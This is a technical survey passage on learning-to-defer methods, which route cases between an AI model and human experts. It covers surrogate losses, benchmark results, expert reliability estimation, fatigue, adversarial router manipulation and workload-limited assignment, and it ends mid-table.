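Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat the model, the router and the expert as one system with one loss. As before, f(x) is the model's answer to case x, h(x) is the expert's, and the router g(x) is 0 for a kept case and 1 for a passed one. Write 1{...} for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. If y is the true answer and c is the expert's fee, measured in errors, the loss is the average over all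 cases of

(1 − g(x)) × 1{f(x) ≠ y} + g(x) × (1{h(x) ≠ y} + c).

Kept cases contribute the model's errors, and passed cases contribute the expert's errors plus her fee.

The router makes a separate choice for each case, so the best router minimises the expected loss on each one. Let a be the model's chance of being right on this case and b the expert's. Keeping the case costs 1 − a on average, and passing it costs 1 − b + c. Passing is at least as good when

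b − a ≥ c.

With no fee, the router should pass the case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for other measures of loss, with the router passing the case if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the fee.

The expert may use information that the router doesn't have, such as what a customer told her on the phone. The rule still works because b is her average accuracy on cases that look like this one to the router, however she reaches her answers.

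In the earlier example, an error cost 100, a review cost 8, and the reviewer was always right, so the threshold was 8%. Now suppose she errs on 5% of cases. Passing her a case costs 8 + 0.05 × 100 = 13 on average, so the router should pass only cases where the model has more than a 13% chance of error. In general, the threshold is R/E plus the expert's chance of error on the case.

The expert's chance of error varies from case to case, so the threshold for deferring does too. Suppose an error costs 100 and passing a purchase to an analyst costs 8. The analyst errs on 2% of purchases by known customers, whose history she can look up, and on 30% of purchases by new ones. If the model has a 20% chance of error on a purchase, the expected cost of keeping it is 20. The expected cost of passing it is 10 if the customer is known and 38 if the customer is new. It is therefore better to pass the known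 customer's purchase and keep the new customer's, but a single cut-off on the model's uncertainty would treat them alike.

In the first worked example, the expert errs on 10% of the routine cases and 15% of the unusual ones, so the thresholds are 18% and 23%. The model errs on 5% of the routine cases and 40% of the unusual ones, so it should still keep the routine cases and pass the unusual ones to the expert. For the 1,000 cases, this costs 4,000 + 200 × 23 = 8,600 in total, compared with 12,000 for the model alone and 19,000 for the expert alone.

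### Why training needs a surrogate

A developer trains a model by changing its internal numbers in small steps that each lower the loss. The system loss can't guide these steps because a small change usually alters no decisions, so the number of errors stays the same, and when a decision does flip, the number jumps. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function chosen so that minimising it should also lead to good decisions.

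A team could also train two ordinary models, one to answer the cases and one to predict whether the expert will be right, and have the router compare their confidences. Raghu and colleagues proposed this in 2019. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, this method finds the best routing rule. But the answering model is trained as if it had to decide every case, which can waste capacity on cases the expert will take anyway.

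Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the problem with two groups of cases and a model that can only separate answers with a straight line. The expert is perfect on the larger group, where no straight line works. A model trained by itself is fitted to both groups at once, so its line is a compromise that is likely to separate neither group well. Training the model together with the router can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the right line to the smaller one.

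### The extra "defer" output

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate trains the model and the router together. Their classifier has the usual output for each possible answer, plus one for "defer". A function called softmax turns the network's scores for these outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. If "defer" has the largest share, the router passes the case to the expert. Otherwise, the model gives the answer with the largest share.

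Let p(y) be the share of the true answer and p(defer) the share of "defer". The loss on one training case is

−log p(y) − 1{h(x) = y} × log p(defer).

The term −log p(y) is the usual loss for a classifier, and it falls as the share of the true answer grows. The other term applies only if the expert was right, and it falls as the share of "defer" grows. If the expert was wrong, only −log p(y) remains, so training moves share from "defer" to the true answer.

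For example, suppose an honest purchase gets shares of 0.6 for "approve", 0.1 for "decline" and 0.3 for "defer". With natural logarithms, −log p(y) is 0.51. If the analyst wrongly declined the purchase, the loss is just this 0.51. If she approved it, the "defer" term adds 1.20.

When the expert is right, the two terms compete for the same total. Suppose 70% of purchases like this one are honest, and the analyst is right on 80% of them. The average loss is

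−0.7 log p(approve) − 0.3 log p(decline) − 0.8 log p(defer).

A sum like this is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights. The weights add up to 1.8, so the shares are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. "Defer" correctly has the largest share, because the analyst is right 80% of the time and the model 70%. If she were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.37, and the purchase would stay with the model.

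This version has no fee and treats all errors alike. Mozannar and Sontag also give a general form in which each output's weight is how much it saves compared with the most expensive option. At the earlier prices, an honest purchase costs 0 to approve, 20 to decline and 8 to pass to an analyst who gets it right. The weights are then 20 for "approve", 0 for "decline" and 12 for "defer".

### What consistency promises

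Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate is consistent, which means that the outputs with the lowest average surrogate loss also follow the best rule on every case. The proof generalises the calculation with the purchases. It lets each case have whatever shares suit it best, so it assumes a model that can represent any pattern and enough data to learn it, and no real system has both.

*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) recounts how Mozannar and others showed in 2023 that consistent surrogates can fail to find a good linear model and router even when some linear pair makes no errors. They proposed a surrogate that does find such a pair, a property called realizable consistency, and by 2025 researchers had surrogates with both kinds of consistency. But realizable consistency helps only if a perfect pair exists, which is unlikely when cases are difficult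 and experts make mistakes. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) still lists this as an open problem.

Consistency can matter little when the model is simple, as Mozannar and Sontag's simulations show. In 200 random versions of the two-group problem, the consistent surrogate only matched separate training. A variant that dropped the −log p(y) term whenever the expert was right beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average, because it let the model ignore the expert's group. But this variant isn't consistent. With a fully flexible model, it would pass to the expert every case on which the expert is right more than half the time, even if the model were right 99% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat the weight of that term as a setting to tune.

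### Repairs to the method

The share of "defer" also gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy, b. At the optimum, p(defer) = b/(1 + b), so b = p(defer)/(1 − p(defer)), and a share of 0.44 corresponds to an accuracy of about 80%. But training doesn't keep the share below one half, and a share of 0.6 would imply that the expert is right 150% of the time, which an operator can't compare with a fee.

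*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) replaces the shared total with separate yes-or-no questions. One output estimates the probability that the answer is "approve", another that it is "decline", and another that the expert will be right. These probabilities need not add up to 1. The operator should still check their calibration on new cases, as with any confidence score.

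Another repair, two-stage or post-hoc training, suits organisations that can't retrain the model, perhaps because it is too large or belongs to a vendor. The developer leaves the model as it is and trains only the router. This takes less compute than training both together (one-stage training), but the model can no longer specialise in the cases that the expert finds hard.

Soen and colleagues propose a two-stage method that uses two reweighted versions of the data. One gives more weight to cases the model handles well, and the other to cases the expert handles well. The router passes a case to the expert if the case is sufficiently more typical of the expert's version than of the model's. In the simplest form, the weight of a case is proportional to exp(−expected loss/γ), where γ controls how strongly the loss affects the weight. The ratio of the two weights then depends only on the difference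 between the two expected losses, so a threshold on the ratio gives the same rule as before. Soen and colleagues report that the operator can change the share of cases passed to the expert without retraining or losing performance.

Mozannar and Sontag meet a coverage target in a similar way. They subtract the highest answer score from the "defer" score, sort the cases by the difference, and pass as many from the top to the expert as the target allows. Ponomarev (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions*, also ranks cases by the expected benefit of passing them. This ranking can differ from a ranking by uncertainty. For example, the model might be 60% likely to be right on one case and the expert 65%, while on another the model is 85% likely to be right and the expert 97%. Passing the first case raises the chance of a correct answer by 5 points and passing the second raises it by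 12, so the second ranks higher even though the model is more confident about it.

### The founding experiments

Madras and colleagues reported that learning to defer made the whole system more accurate and less biased, even when the expert was biased or inconsistent.

Mozannar and Sontag found a weakness in that method when they adapted its loss to more than two possible answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the system learned never to pass a case to the expert, because the model's training loss fell toward zero while the expert's stayed constant.

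The table shows how much their own surrogate gained over training the model and the predictor of the expert's accuracy separately.

| Data | Expert | Gain over separate training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Simulated: perfect on some classes, guesses on the rest | 1.0 point of accuracy on average |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Simulated: 94% right on 30 to 90 of the 100 classes, guesses on the rest | 1.6 points of accuracy on average |
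| CIFAR-10H photographs | Drawn at random from real crowdworkers' answers | 1.2 points of accuracy |
| 24,783 tweets, some with hate speech | Simulated: less accurate on African-American English | 0.5 points of accuracy |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | Simulated: always right if the image shows support devices, 70% right otherwise | 0.016 to 0.043 in the best AUC, depending on the finding |

The gains were modest but larger when data were scarce. With only 2,000 training photographs from CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. Mozannar and Sontag also compared the methods on chest X-rays at equal coverage, and the surrogate did better throughout. Its advantage grew as the simulated expert's accuracy became more uneven, which makes sense because a router gains little from modelling an expert who is equally good at everything.

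The CIFAR-10H result is harder to interpret because which method is better depends on what the experts' time costs. The surrogate got 96.3% right and passed 48% of the photographs to the crowdworkers, while separate training got 95.1% right and passed only 21%. The crowdworkers alone averaged 95.2%, so separate training roughly matched them with about a fifth of their work, and the surrogate beat them by about a percentage point with about half.

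The CIFAR-10H experiment also shows how to train with few expert answers. Mozannar and Sontag had crowdworkers' answers for only 5,000 of the 55,000 training photographs, so they trained a model on those to predict when the expert would err, then used its predictions for the rest. This works because the surrogate depends only on whether the expert was right, not on her answer. But an expert who is right on 95% of 5,000 cases makes only about 250 errors for the model to learn from.

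A router can also make a system less fair than either the model or the expert alone. In the tweet experiment, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the router was trained separately, the gap for the whole system rose to 0.449. An auditor therefore has to measure false alarms by group for the system as a whole.

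### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons are less favourable to learned routers. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned routers with five measures of uncertainty on 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. As a router passes more images to the expert, balanced accuracy on the images it keeps should rise. It did so with three of the uncertainty measures. With the learned routers, it began to fall once one had passed about 15% of images and the other about 40%.

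The learned routers were also hard to control. Slight changes to the penalty for passing an image led to large changes in the share of images passed, and changing that share required retraining. The two-stage router learned to pass mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not the model was likely to get them wrong. With the uncertainty measures, small changes to the threshold sometimes made the router pass every image, and one popular measure, Monte Carlo dropout, lowered accuracy on the kept images.

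The study did not test comparing the model with an expert, because the learned routers had a fixed penalty for passing on a case and no expert answers to learn from, and Wundram and Baumgartner scored only the images that were not passed on. It does suggest that an organisation without data on its experts has little reason to train a router rather than set a threshold on uncertainty.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) compared methods on the whole system, including the experts. Its router uses conformal prediction and needs no training beyond calibration. On CIFAR-10H, it was competitive with the learned methods while using 3% as many expert labels. It passed 49% to 64% of cases to experts, and the learned methods passed substantially more. CIFAR-10H leaves little room for improvement, though, since the best expert alone was right on 98.95% of the photographs. On HAM10000, a set of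 skin lesion images, the router beat every learned method with two of the three networks tested and came second with the third.

The trouble arises partly because answers and experts share the same total weight in the standard surrogate. If 20 experts are each right on 95% of cases, their weights add up to 19, against 1 for all the answers combined. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) found that several methods compensated for weak classifiers by passing too many cases to experts. With 20 crowdworkers available, one method passed on at least 99% of the photographs, so its high accuracy came almost entirely from them. The paper proposes training the scores for answers and experts separately. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) reports a related failure to train the classifier properly, and tests its remedy on microscope images labelled by professional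 annotators.

These results make high system accuracy hard to interpret by itself. A buyer should also ask what share of cases the router passed to the expert and how accurate the expert would have been alone.

### Inputs altered to mislead the router

An attacker can target the router instead of the model's answer. A small change to the input may change whether the model keeps a case or passes it to an expert. In the example where the shares were 0.39 for "approve" and 0.44 for "defer", a fraudster who could change a few details of the purchase might reverse their order, and the model would approve it without review. Montreuil lists other aims, such as sending cases to weaker experts, raising costs and overloading the people who review cases. An attacker can achieve any of these aims without making the model give a wrong answer.

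The main proposed defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the system on inputs altered to do the most damage. Montreuil and colleagues published a version for two-stage training in 2025. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Letian and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models and routers trained together. It reports better resistance to attacks on benchmark datasets, with no loss of performance on unaltered inputs.

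Adversarial training generally protects only against the kinds and sizes of change that the developer anticipated. A fraudster can also open a new account or split a purchase into several smaller ones. An operator can add checks that don't depend on the router's scores, such as a fixed rule for large payments and a review of a random sample of the cases the AI keeps. An attacker can't influence a random draw by changing the input, though a small sample will miss most individual attacks.

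### Data that change after training

A learned router depends on estimates of the model's accuracy and the expert's, and both can be wrong on new kinds of cases. Wundram and Baumgartner tested this by adding blur or noise to the retinal photographs. Blur had less effect than noise. With noise, the two-stage router consistently passed images to the expert that the model would have classified correctly. The best method was SWAG, which estimates uncertainty from how much the answers vary across slightly different versions of the same network.

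They also tried photographs from a camera that had supplied none of the training data. No model classified these well enough to make a comparison of routers meaningful. In that situation, the operator should pass every case to the expert until she has a model that works on the new images.

*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) adds a detector that compares each new case with the training data before the router sees it. Unfamiliar cases go straight to a person, since people often handle them better, and the router assigns the rest as before. The operator can adjust how unfamiliar a case must be to bypass the router, because the model may still beat the person on cases that differ only slightly from the training data.

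Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead switch between deferral policies based on estimated epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little relevant data. They report better results than existing methods in fraud detection, including when experts' time and data on their past decisions were limited.

A router can also keep learning as new cases arrive. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested this on noisy CIFAR-10 photographs with crowdworkers' answers. The router learned to choose more accurate experts than a baseline that passed a photograph to a random expert whenever the model's confidence fell below 50%. This baseline is weak because it doesn't try to choose among the experts. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies how to defer when the experts themselves change, for instance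 when they get tired.

### Correcting the expert's answer

All the methods so far use the expert's answer as she gives it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) treats the answer as evidence, which the system can correct before using it. The paper's example is a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its raw forecasts may not be worth obtaining, but they become useful once the system subtracts the bias.

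The method applies to numerical predictions. If M is the expert's answer and f is the model's, the final prediction is

M + Δ(M − f),

where Δ is a correction that depends on how far the expert disagrees with the model. The system chooses the expert and fixes the function Δ before it sees her answer. It learns Δ from earlier cases, and in the experiments Δ was a cubic polynomial, so it could also correct an expert who exaggerates large changes.

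Suppose an expert's forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average, and her random errors around that average have a variance of 1. Her mean squared error is 3² + 1 = 10. If the model's is 4 and her fee counts as 1 on the same scale, the total loss is 11 with the expert and 4 with the model, so an ordinary router would never send her a case. Subtracting 3 degrees from her forecasts reduces her error to 1 and her total loss to 2, which is less than the model's 4.

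Montreuil and colleagues derive the general condition. Correction lowers the best achievable cost when the error it removes exceeds the expert's disadvantage without it. Here it removes 9 and her disadvantage is 11 − 4 = 7, so the cost falls by 2. Correction doesn't help if her errors are random, or if she is so much worse than the alternatives that even her corrected answer isn't worth the fee.

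The system has to learn the correction while deciding whether to ask the expert. Early corrections are poor, so a useful expert can look not worth consulting. If the system then stops asking her, it never gets the data to improve the correction. Montreuil and colleagues give a bonus to experts whose value is still uncertain, and they account for the error from an unfinished correction. They prove that, under their assumptions, the average extra loss compared with the best possible choices shrinks toward zero over time.

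In tests on one synthetic and three weather datasets, the method's total cost was 2% to 7% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used answers unchanged. Most of the gain seems to come from the correction rather than the routing. When Montreuil and colleagues gave a simpler router the same correction, that router did equally well on three of the four datasets. When they raised the fee to 50 times the original on one weather dataset, the system went from asking on 96% of cases to 0.1%, and its advantage almost disappeared.

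The experts in these tests were simulated sensors and other models, not people. The method also requires the true outcome after every case, which is realistic for tomorrow's temperature but not for a declined purchase. It also assumes that each expert's pattern of error stays the same, but an appraiser who discovers that the system always lowers her estimates could start to raise them.

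## Estimating how reliable each expert is

To decide whether to hand a case to an expert, the router needs an estimate of how likely the expert is to get it right. Developers can't observe this probability directly, so they have to estimate it from the expert's past decisions, and there are usually too few of those to do this reliably.

### Counting past decisions

The simplest estimate is the share of similar cases that the expert got right. Accuracy can vary with the kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag report that crowdworkers correctly labelled 91.0% of the cats and 97.8% of the horses in the CIFAR-10H photographs. But each worker labelled only 200 photographs in ten classes, or about 20 cats. If a worker gets 18 of 20 cats right, the 95% confidence interval for her accuracy on cats runs from about 70% to 97%. She would have to label about 90 photographs of each animal for a gap as large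 as the one between cats and horses to reach twice its standard error, the usual minimum for telling a gap from chance.

Finer categories leave even fewer of an expert's decisions in each one. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues tested a method that describes each expert by her accuracy in every class (*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, 2026). The method did badly on photographs in 100 classes, and they attribute this to its reliance on counts.

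A common fix is to pull each estimate toward the team's average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose the team is right on 90% of cases of one kind, and the developer gives that average the weight of 20 decisions by adding 20 imaginary decisions to each analyst's record, 18 of them right. An analyst who has got 4 of 5 cases right then has an estimated accuracy of (4 + 18)/(5 + 20) = 88%, rather than 80%. After she gets 80 of 100 right, her estimate is 98/120, or about 82%.

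An expert's record can also be misleading because the router chose the cases. In the earlier example with two analysts, the best assignment gave Ana the hard cases and Ben the easy ones, and each was right 90% of the time. Their overall records would look the same, although Ana is better than Ben at both kinds. A fair comparison needs cases of the same kind or cases assigned at random.

### Inferring missing answers

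Mozannar and Sontag fill in an expert's missing answers by predicting where she would err. For a large team, this would require a separate model for every person, trained on very little data. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) instead train one model for the whole team in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*.

The model receives a new case and a small set of one expert's past decisions, each paired with the true answer. It weights the past decisions by their relevance to the new case and predicts whether the expert would get it right. It also learns from cases she never saw. If its prediction for a lightly altered copy of an image is at least 95% confident, that prediction is treated as correct, and the model is trained to repeat it on a heavily distorted copy. The trained model fills in the expert's missing answers, using the true answer where it predicts she would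 be right and a random wrong answer elsewhere. A router can train on the completed record.

Ramgolam and colleagues varied the number of real answers per expert, starting at 20 for CIFAR-10, and report that the router quickly came close to one trained on the experts' complete answers. But they simulated the ten experts and made them easy to learn. On CIFAR-10, each expert was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two, so one answer per class would be enough to learn that expert's accuracy on every class. A router would learn much less from twenty answers by a person who is right on 91% of cats and 98% of horses.

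### Asking fewer experts during training

Standard training with several experts requires an answer from every expert on every case, so 10,000 cases and four experts mean 40,000 answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that uses at most one expert per case, which limits the total to 10,000.

The algorithm keeps a set of candidate routers. For each case, it picks an expert at random and measures how much the loss for choosing that expert varies across the candidates. The more the loss varies, the more likely the algorithm is to ask the expert. If the loss is the same for every candidate, the expert's answer can't help choose between them, so the algorithm doesn't ask. As answers come in, it drops the candidates that have done clearly worse than the best one.

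The algorithm asks about some cases more than others, so each answer is weighted by the inverse of its probability of being collected. With four experts, each has a 1/4 chance of being selected. If the algorithm then asks the selected expert with probability 1/2, the answer had a 1/8 chance of being collected, so it counts eight times.

DeSalvo and colleagues report the same accuracy as full training with less than 40% of the queries, and larger savings with more experts. Some of the saving follows from the design, since with four experts, one query per case is at most 25% of the full number. The experts must also be available during training because each question depends on earlier answers, which is easier to arrange with a language model than with a radiologist.

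### New experts

A router trained on one team has no data on people who join later. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) addresses this by training the router on many experts, each represented by a small sample of past decisions. When someone new joins, a network summarizes a sample of their past decisions, and the router uses that summary without being retrained. The router can then send a case to an expert who is weak overall but has done well on similar cases.

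The method fails when the new expert has no past decisions. In that test, the router kept nearly 99% of cases for the model. A hospital using it this way would send a new radiologist almost no cases, so she would never build up a record. The paper suggests using a second router, trained for the average expert, for anyone without a record. A hospital could also have her read a set of old scans with known outcomes before she starts.

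It is not clear how much adapting to individuals helps. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with simpler routers, using simulated experts who tire. On the two datasets with few classes, the method did only slightly better than routers that ignored who the expert was.

### When the experts' answers are the only truth

The methods so far compare the expert with a true answer, but in many fields there is none apart from what experts decide. Zhang and colleagues took the majority vote as the truth for two of their datasets. One contains colon tissue images labelled by three pathologists. The other contains microscope images of mouse bone, and only 8 of its 79 annotators had labelled the whole set.

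Scoring experts against their own majority vote overstates their accuracy, because each expert's vote helps decide the answer she is scored against. If three experts are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and err independently, each will agree with the majority 84% of the time. The vote also gives a poor expert as much weight as a good one. Keeping only the cases on which everyone agrees avoids some wrong labels, but it removes the difficult cases, which matter most for routing.

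In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the truth and each expert's reliability together. It works because experts who are often right also tend to agree with one another. Take three analysts, A, B and C, who judge the same purchases as fraudulent or honest. Assume that they err independently and that each is equally accurate on both kinds of purchase. Two analysts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are r and s, they agree at the rate

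rs + (1 − r)(1 − s).

Doubling this rate and subtracting 1 gives (2r − 1)(2s − 1), which has one factor for each analyst. An analyst's factor is 0 if they guess and 1 if they are always right.

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's number: 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. Her number is therefore 0.8, and her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. None of this requires knowing the truth about any purchase. But accuracies of 10% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C would produce the same agreement, so we have to assume that the analysts do better than guessing.

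Dawid and Skene's full method handles any number of possible answers and allows an expert to be better at one kind of case than another. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each expert's error rates against them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer on every case, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. Suppose experts A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whether a purchase is fraudulent or honest, and the two are equally likely beforehand. If A calls a purchase fraudulent and B and C call it honest, the chance of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if it is fraudulent and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is honest. The probability of fraud is therefore 49%, whereas a majority vote would simply record the purchase as honest.

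The method fails when analysts share errors. If A is still right 90% of the time, but B and C follow the same flawed guideline, B and C might always give the same answer and be right 70% of the time. They would then agree with each other on every purchase, and each would agree with A on 66%. From these rates, the calculation would put A's accuracy at 66% and B's and C's at 100%, ranking the best analyst last. More data would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

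An analyst needs at least four experts to check whether the agreement rates are consistent with independent errors, because three experts give only three rates, all of which are needed to estimate their three unknown accuracies. Adding experts does not reveal an error that all of them share, such as missing a tumour that nobody can see on the scan. Experts who see the model's answer before giving their own may also repeat its mistakes. An analyst can find these shared errors by using outside evidence on at least a sample of cases, such as a biopsy or a customer's later report of fraud.

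### Reliability that changes with time

An expert's accuracy can change as they get tired, lose concentration or improve with practice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Large changes were much rarer among the CIFAR-10H crowdworkers. Only 18 of 2,571 were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first.

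The paper proposes a router that uses an expert's recent record to decide whether to pass her each case. The router is a network with memory, and its inputs are the image and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. The router gets this feedback only on cases it passed to her, so between those cases it keeps the last result. Tracking her record is useful only if her accuracy rises above or falls below the model's during the session, because otherwise the best decision for a given case never changes.

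The main experiments used simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real CIFAR-10H annotators. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 collapsed briefly and recovered, and annotator 54 declined late in the session. A smaller test replayed each annotator's 200 real answers. The table compares the accuracy of the whole system with that of a standard router, which has no information about time.

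| Annotator | Simulated: standard router | Simulated: with recent record | Real answers: standard router | Real answers: with recent record | Gain on real answers, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 87.7% | 91.5% | 3.8 (1.7 to 6.0) |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 1.8 (0.5 to 3.3) |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 95.3% | 96.1% | 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) |

Very little of this gain comes from the record. Withholding it lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points in the simulations. A simpler router with no record, but with a separate "defer" output for each position in the session, did about as well. Both routers had learned in training when each annotator would get worse. That would help in practice only if each annotator got worse at about the same point in every session.

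The test on real answers can't settle this. The researchers built each training curve from the same 200 answers they later replayed, so the timing of the decline was known in advance. The replay does show that the gains persist when errors depend on which photographs the annotator found hard.

The record is more useful when the expert departs from her usual pattern. When an annotator's accuracy unexpectedly fell by 15 points, the record added 0.2 to 0.6 points, depending on the annotator. Delayed results were the most damaging kind of poor feedback. For annotator 454, delivering results only every ten photographs reduced the record's contribution from 0.36 to 0.15 points, while reversing 30% of the results at random reduced it only to 0.27. This is a problem for medicine, where a diagnosis may take weeks to confirm.

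On chest X-rays, the average AUROC over 14 findings rose from 0.792 to 0.836. The researchers again simulated the expert, using a pattern of fatigue from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. That study measured how closely the trainees' reports matched the final versions, not how accurate they were, so the researchers rescaled the pattern to the accuracy range of three real radiologists, 69.5% to 88.5%. At that scale, the changes were too small to alter the decision to defer over the week. They then amplified the swings within each day sixfold, which produced an expert whose accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The paper calls this a stress test, and the gain in AUROC does not estimate what a hospital would see.

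### Fatigue from workload

Zhang and colleagues tie fatigue to the number of cases the expert has already decided in a session, rather than to time. In their model, her accuracy first rises as she warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve toward a floor, and she doesn't recover until the next session. In one of their example settings, with a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after five cases, and drops to about 85% after 38 and 73% after 60.

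Under this model, once the expert has warmed up, each case passed to her makes her slightly less accurate on later ones. The router should therefore sometimes keep a case that she would be a little more likely than the AI to get right, so that she is more accurate on harder cases later. Zhang and colleagues train such a router with reinforcement learning, by trial and error over many simulated sessions, and set limits on the share of cases it may pass.

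They report that their router is more accurate than four existing methods at every level of coverage on four datasets. The comparison favours their router because the simulated experts tire according to the workload count it receives as input, while the other methods assume that accuracy is constant. In practice, sending an expert fewer cases in the morning keeps her more accurate in the afternoon if fatigue depends on workload, but not if it depends on how long she has been at work.

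### Learning about experts while routing

A router can also update its estimates after every case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* studies this when experts can join or leave the pool and their accuracy can change. After each case, the router learns only whether the answer it used was right, not what the other experts would have said.

The router therefore has to explore, sometimes picking at random among the available experts and possible answers. In a test on 100,000 news articles, it was scheduled to explore on half of the first 400 articles and about 6% overall. Each of the three simulated experts was perfect on two of four topics and guessed on the rest, and their specialties shifted over time. The router still mostly chose experts who were right. But exploration here includes giving random answers, which no hospital could accept, so a clinical version would have to explore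 only among qualified experts.

The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, the total extra loss over T cases compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3). The bound on the average extra loss per case therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

Without exploration, a router can permanently stop sending cases to an expert. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time, and an expert's accuracy drops from 95% to 70% during an illness. Her errors lower the router's estimate of her accuracy, and it stops sending her cases. When she recovers, the router gets no new answers from her, so its estimate stays at 70%. Overestimates correct themselves, because an expert whose accuracy falls while she is still receiving cases makes errors that the router can learn from.

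*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* suggests occasionally sending her a case to gather feedback. If the router sends her 20 of each day's 1,000 cases, this causes about three extra errors a day while her accuracy is 70%. Two days of these cases are usually enough to tell whether her accuracy is 70% or 95%, if the true answers arrive quickly. Test cases with known answers would take up her time but wouldn't cause any wrong decisions.

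### The limits of simulated experts

Researchers simulate experts because public datasets rarely contain the expert answers needed for training. CIFAR-10H has human answers only for the 10,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set, and the chest X-ray collection does not record any individual radiologist's accuracy over time.

Simulation usually makes deferral look better than it is. In the experiments on drift and fatigue, the simulated expert's accuracy did not depend on the difficulty of the case, so it was as high on images that were hard for the model as on any others. In the earlier example of ambiguous X-rays, the model erred on 40% and the radiologist on 35%, so passing 100 of them to the radiologist would prevent only five errors. Passing them to a simulated expert with an 18% error rate on all cases would appear to prevent 22. Simulations also leave out any change in how experts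 work once they learn that a router is scoring them.

### Records as a tool for monitoring staff

An hourly log of each expert's right and wrong answers is also a detailed record of her performance at work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* warns that employers could use such records to monitor individuals, and recommends using them only for deferral decisions. It also notes that when a router estimates that an expert is tired, it gives the model more cases, which reduces human oversight just when the model may be wrong, so the paper recommends that experts remain able to override the model.

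The objection is strong because individual records are often too thin to support a judgement about a person, and a low score may only mean that the router sent that person the hardest cases. Using the records for pay or discipline would also make them less reliable, because experts would have a reason to avoid difficult cases and, where colleagues' answers serve as the truth, to copy one another. Copying creates the shared errors that agreement models can't handle. An employer can reduce the risk by estimating fatigue for the team as a whole. The experiments on drift did not test this approach, because they fitted each router to one person's curve.

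## Assigning cases to experts when their time is limited

A router that sends each case to the person most likely to get it right can overload the best experts. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, trained a router on colon tissue images with answers from three pathologists, who were right 91%, 87% and 99% of the time. With no workload limits, the router sent 46% of the images to the most accurate pathologist and 12% to the least accurate, and left about a quarter for the AI model to classify.

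Sending more cases to the most accurate experts can overwork them and make them less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. They also consider assigning cases this way unfair where pay is fixed, because the most accurate radiologists do more work for the same money.

### The assignment problem

The alternative is to choose for all the cases together. Let C(i, j) be the expected cost of giving case i to decision-maker j, where 0 stands for the model and 1 to J for the experts. Let x(i, j) be 1 if case i goes to j and 0 otherwise, and let K(j) be the number of cases expert j can take. The assignment problem is to minimise

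the sum of C(i, j) × x(i, j) over all cases and decision-makers,

on two conditions: each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and each expert j gets at most K(j) cases. If reviews are free and all errors cost the same, this amounts to maximising the expected number of correct answers.

The table gives the chances of being right on four cases. Each expert has time for one.

| Case | Model | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
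|---|---|---|---|
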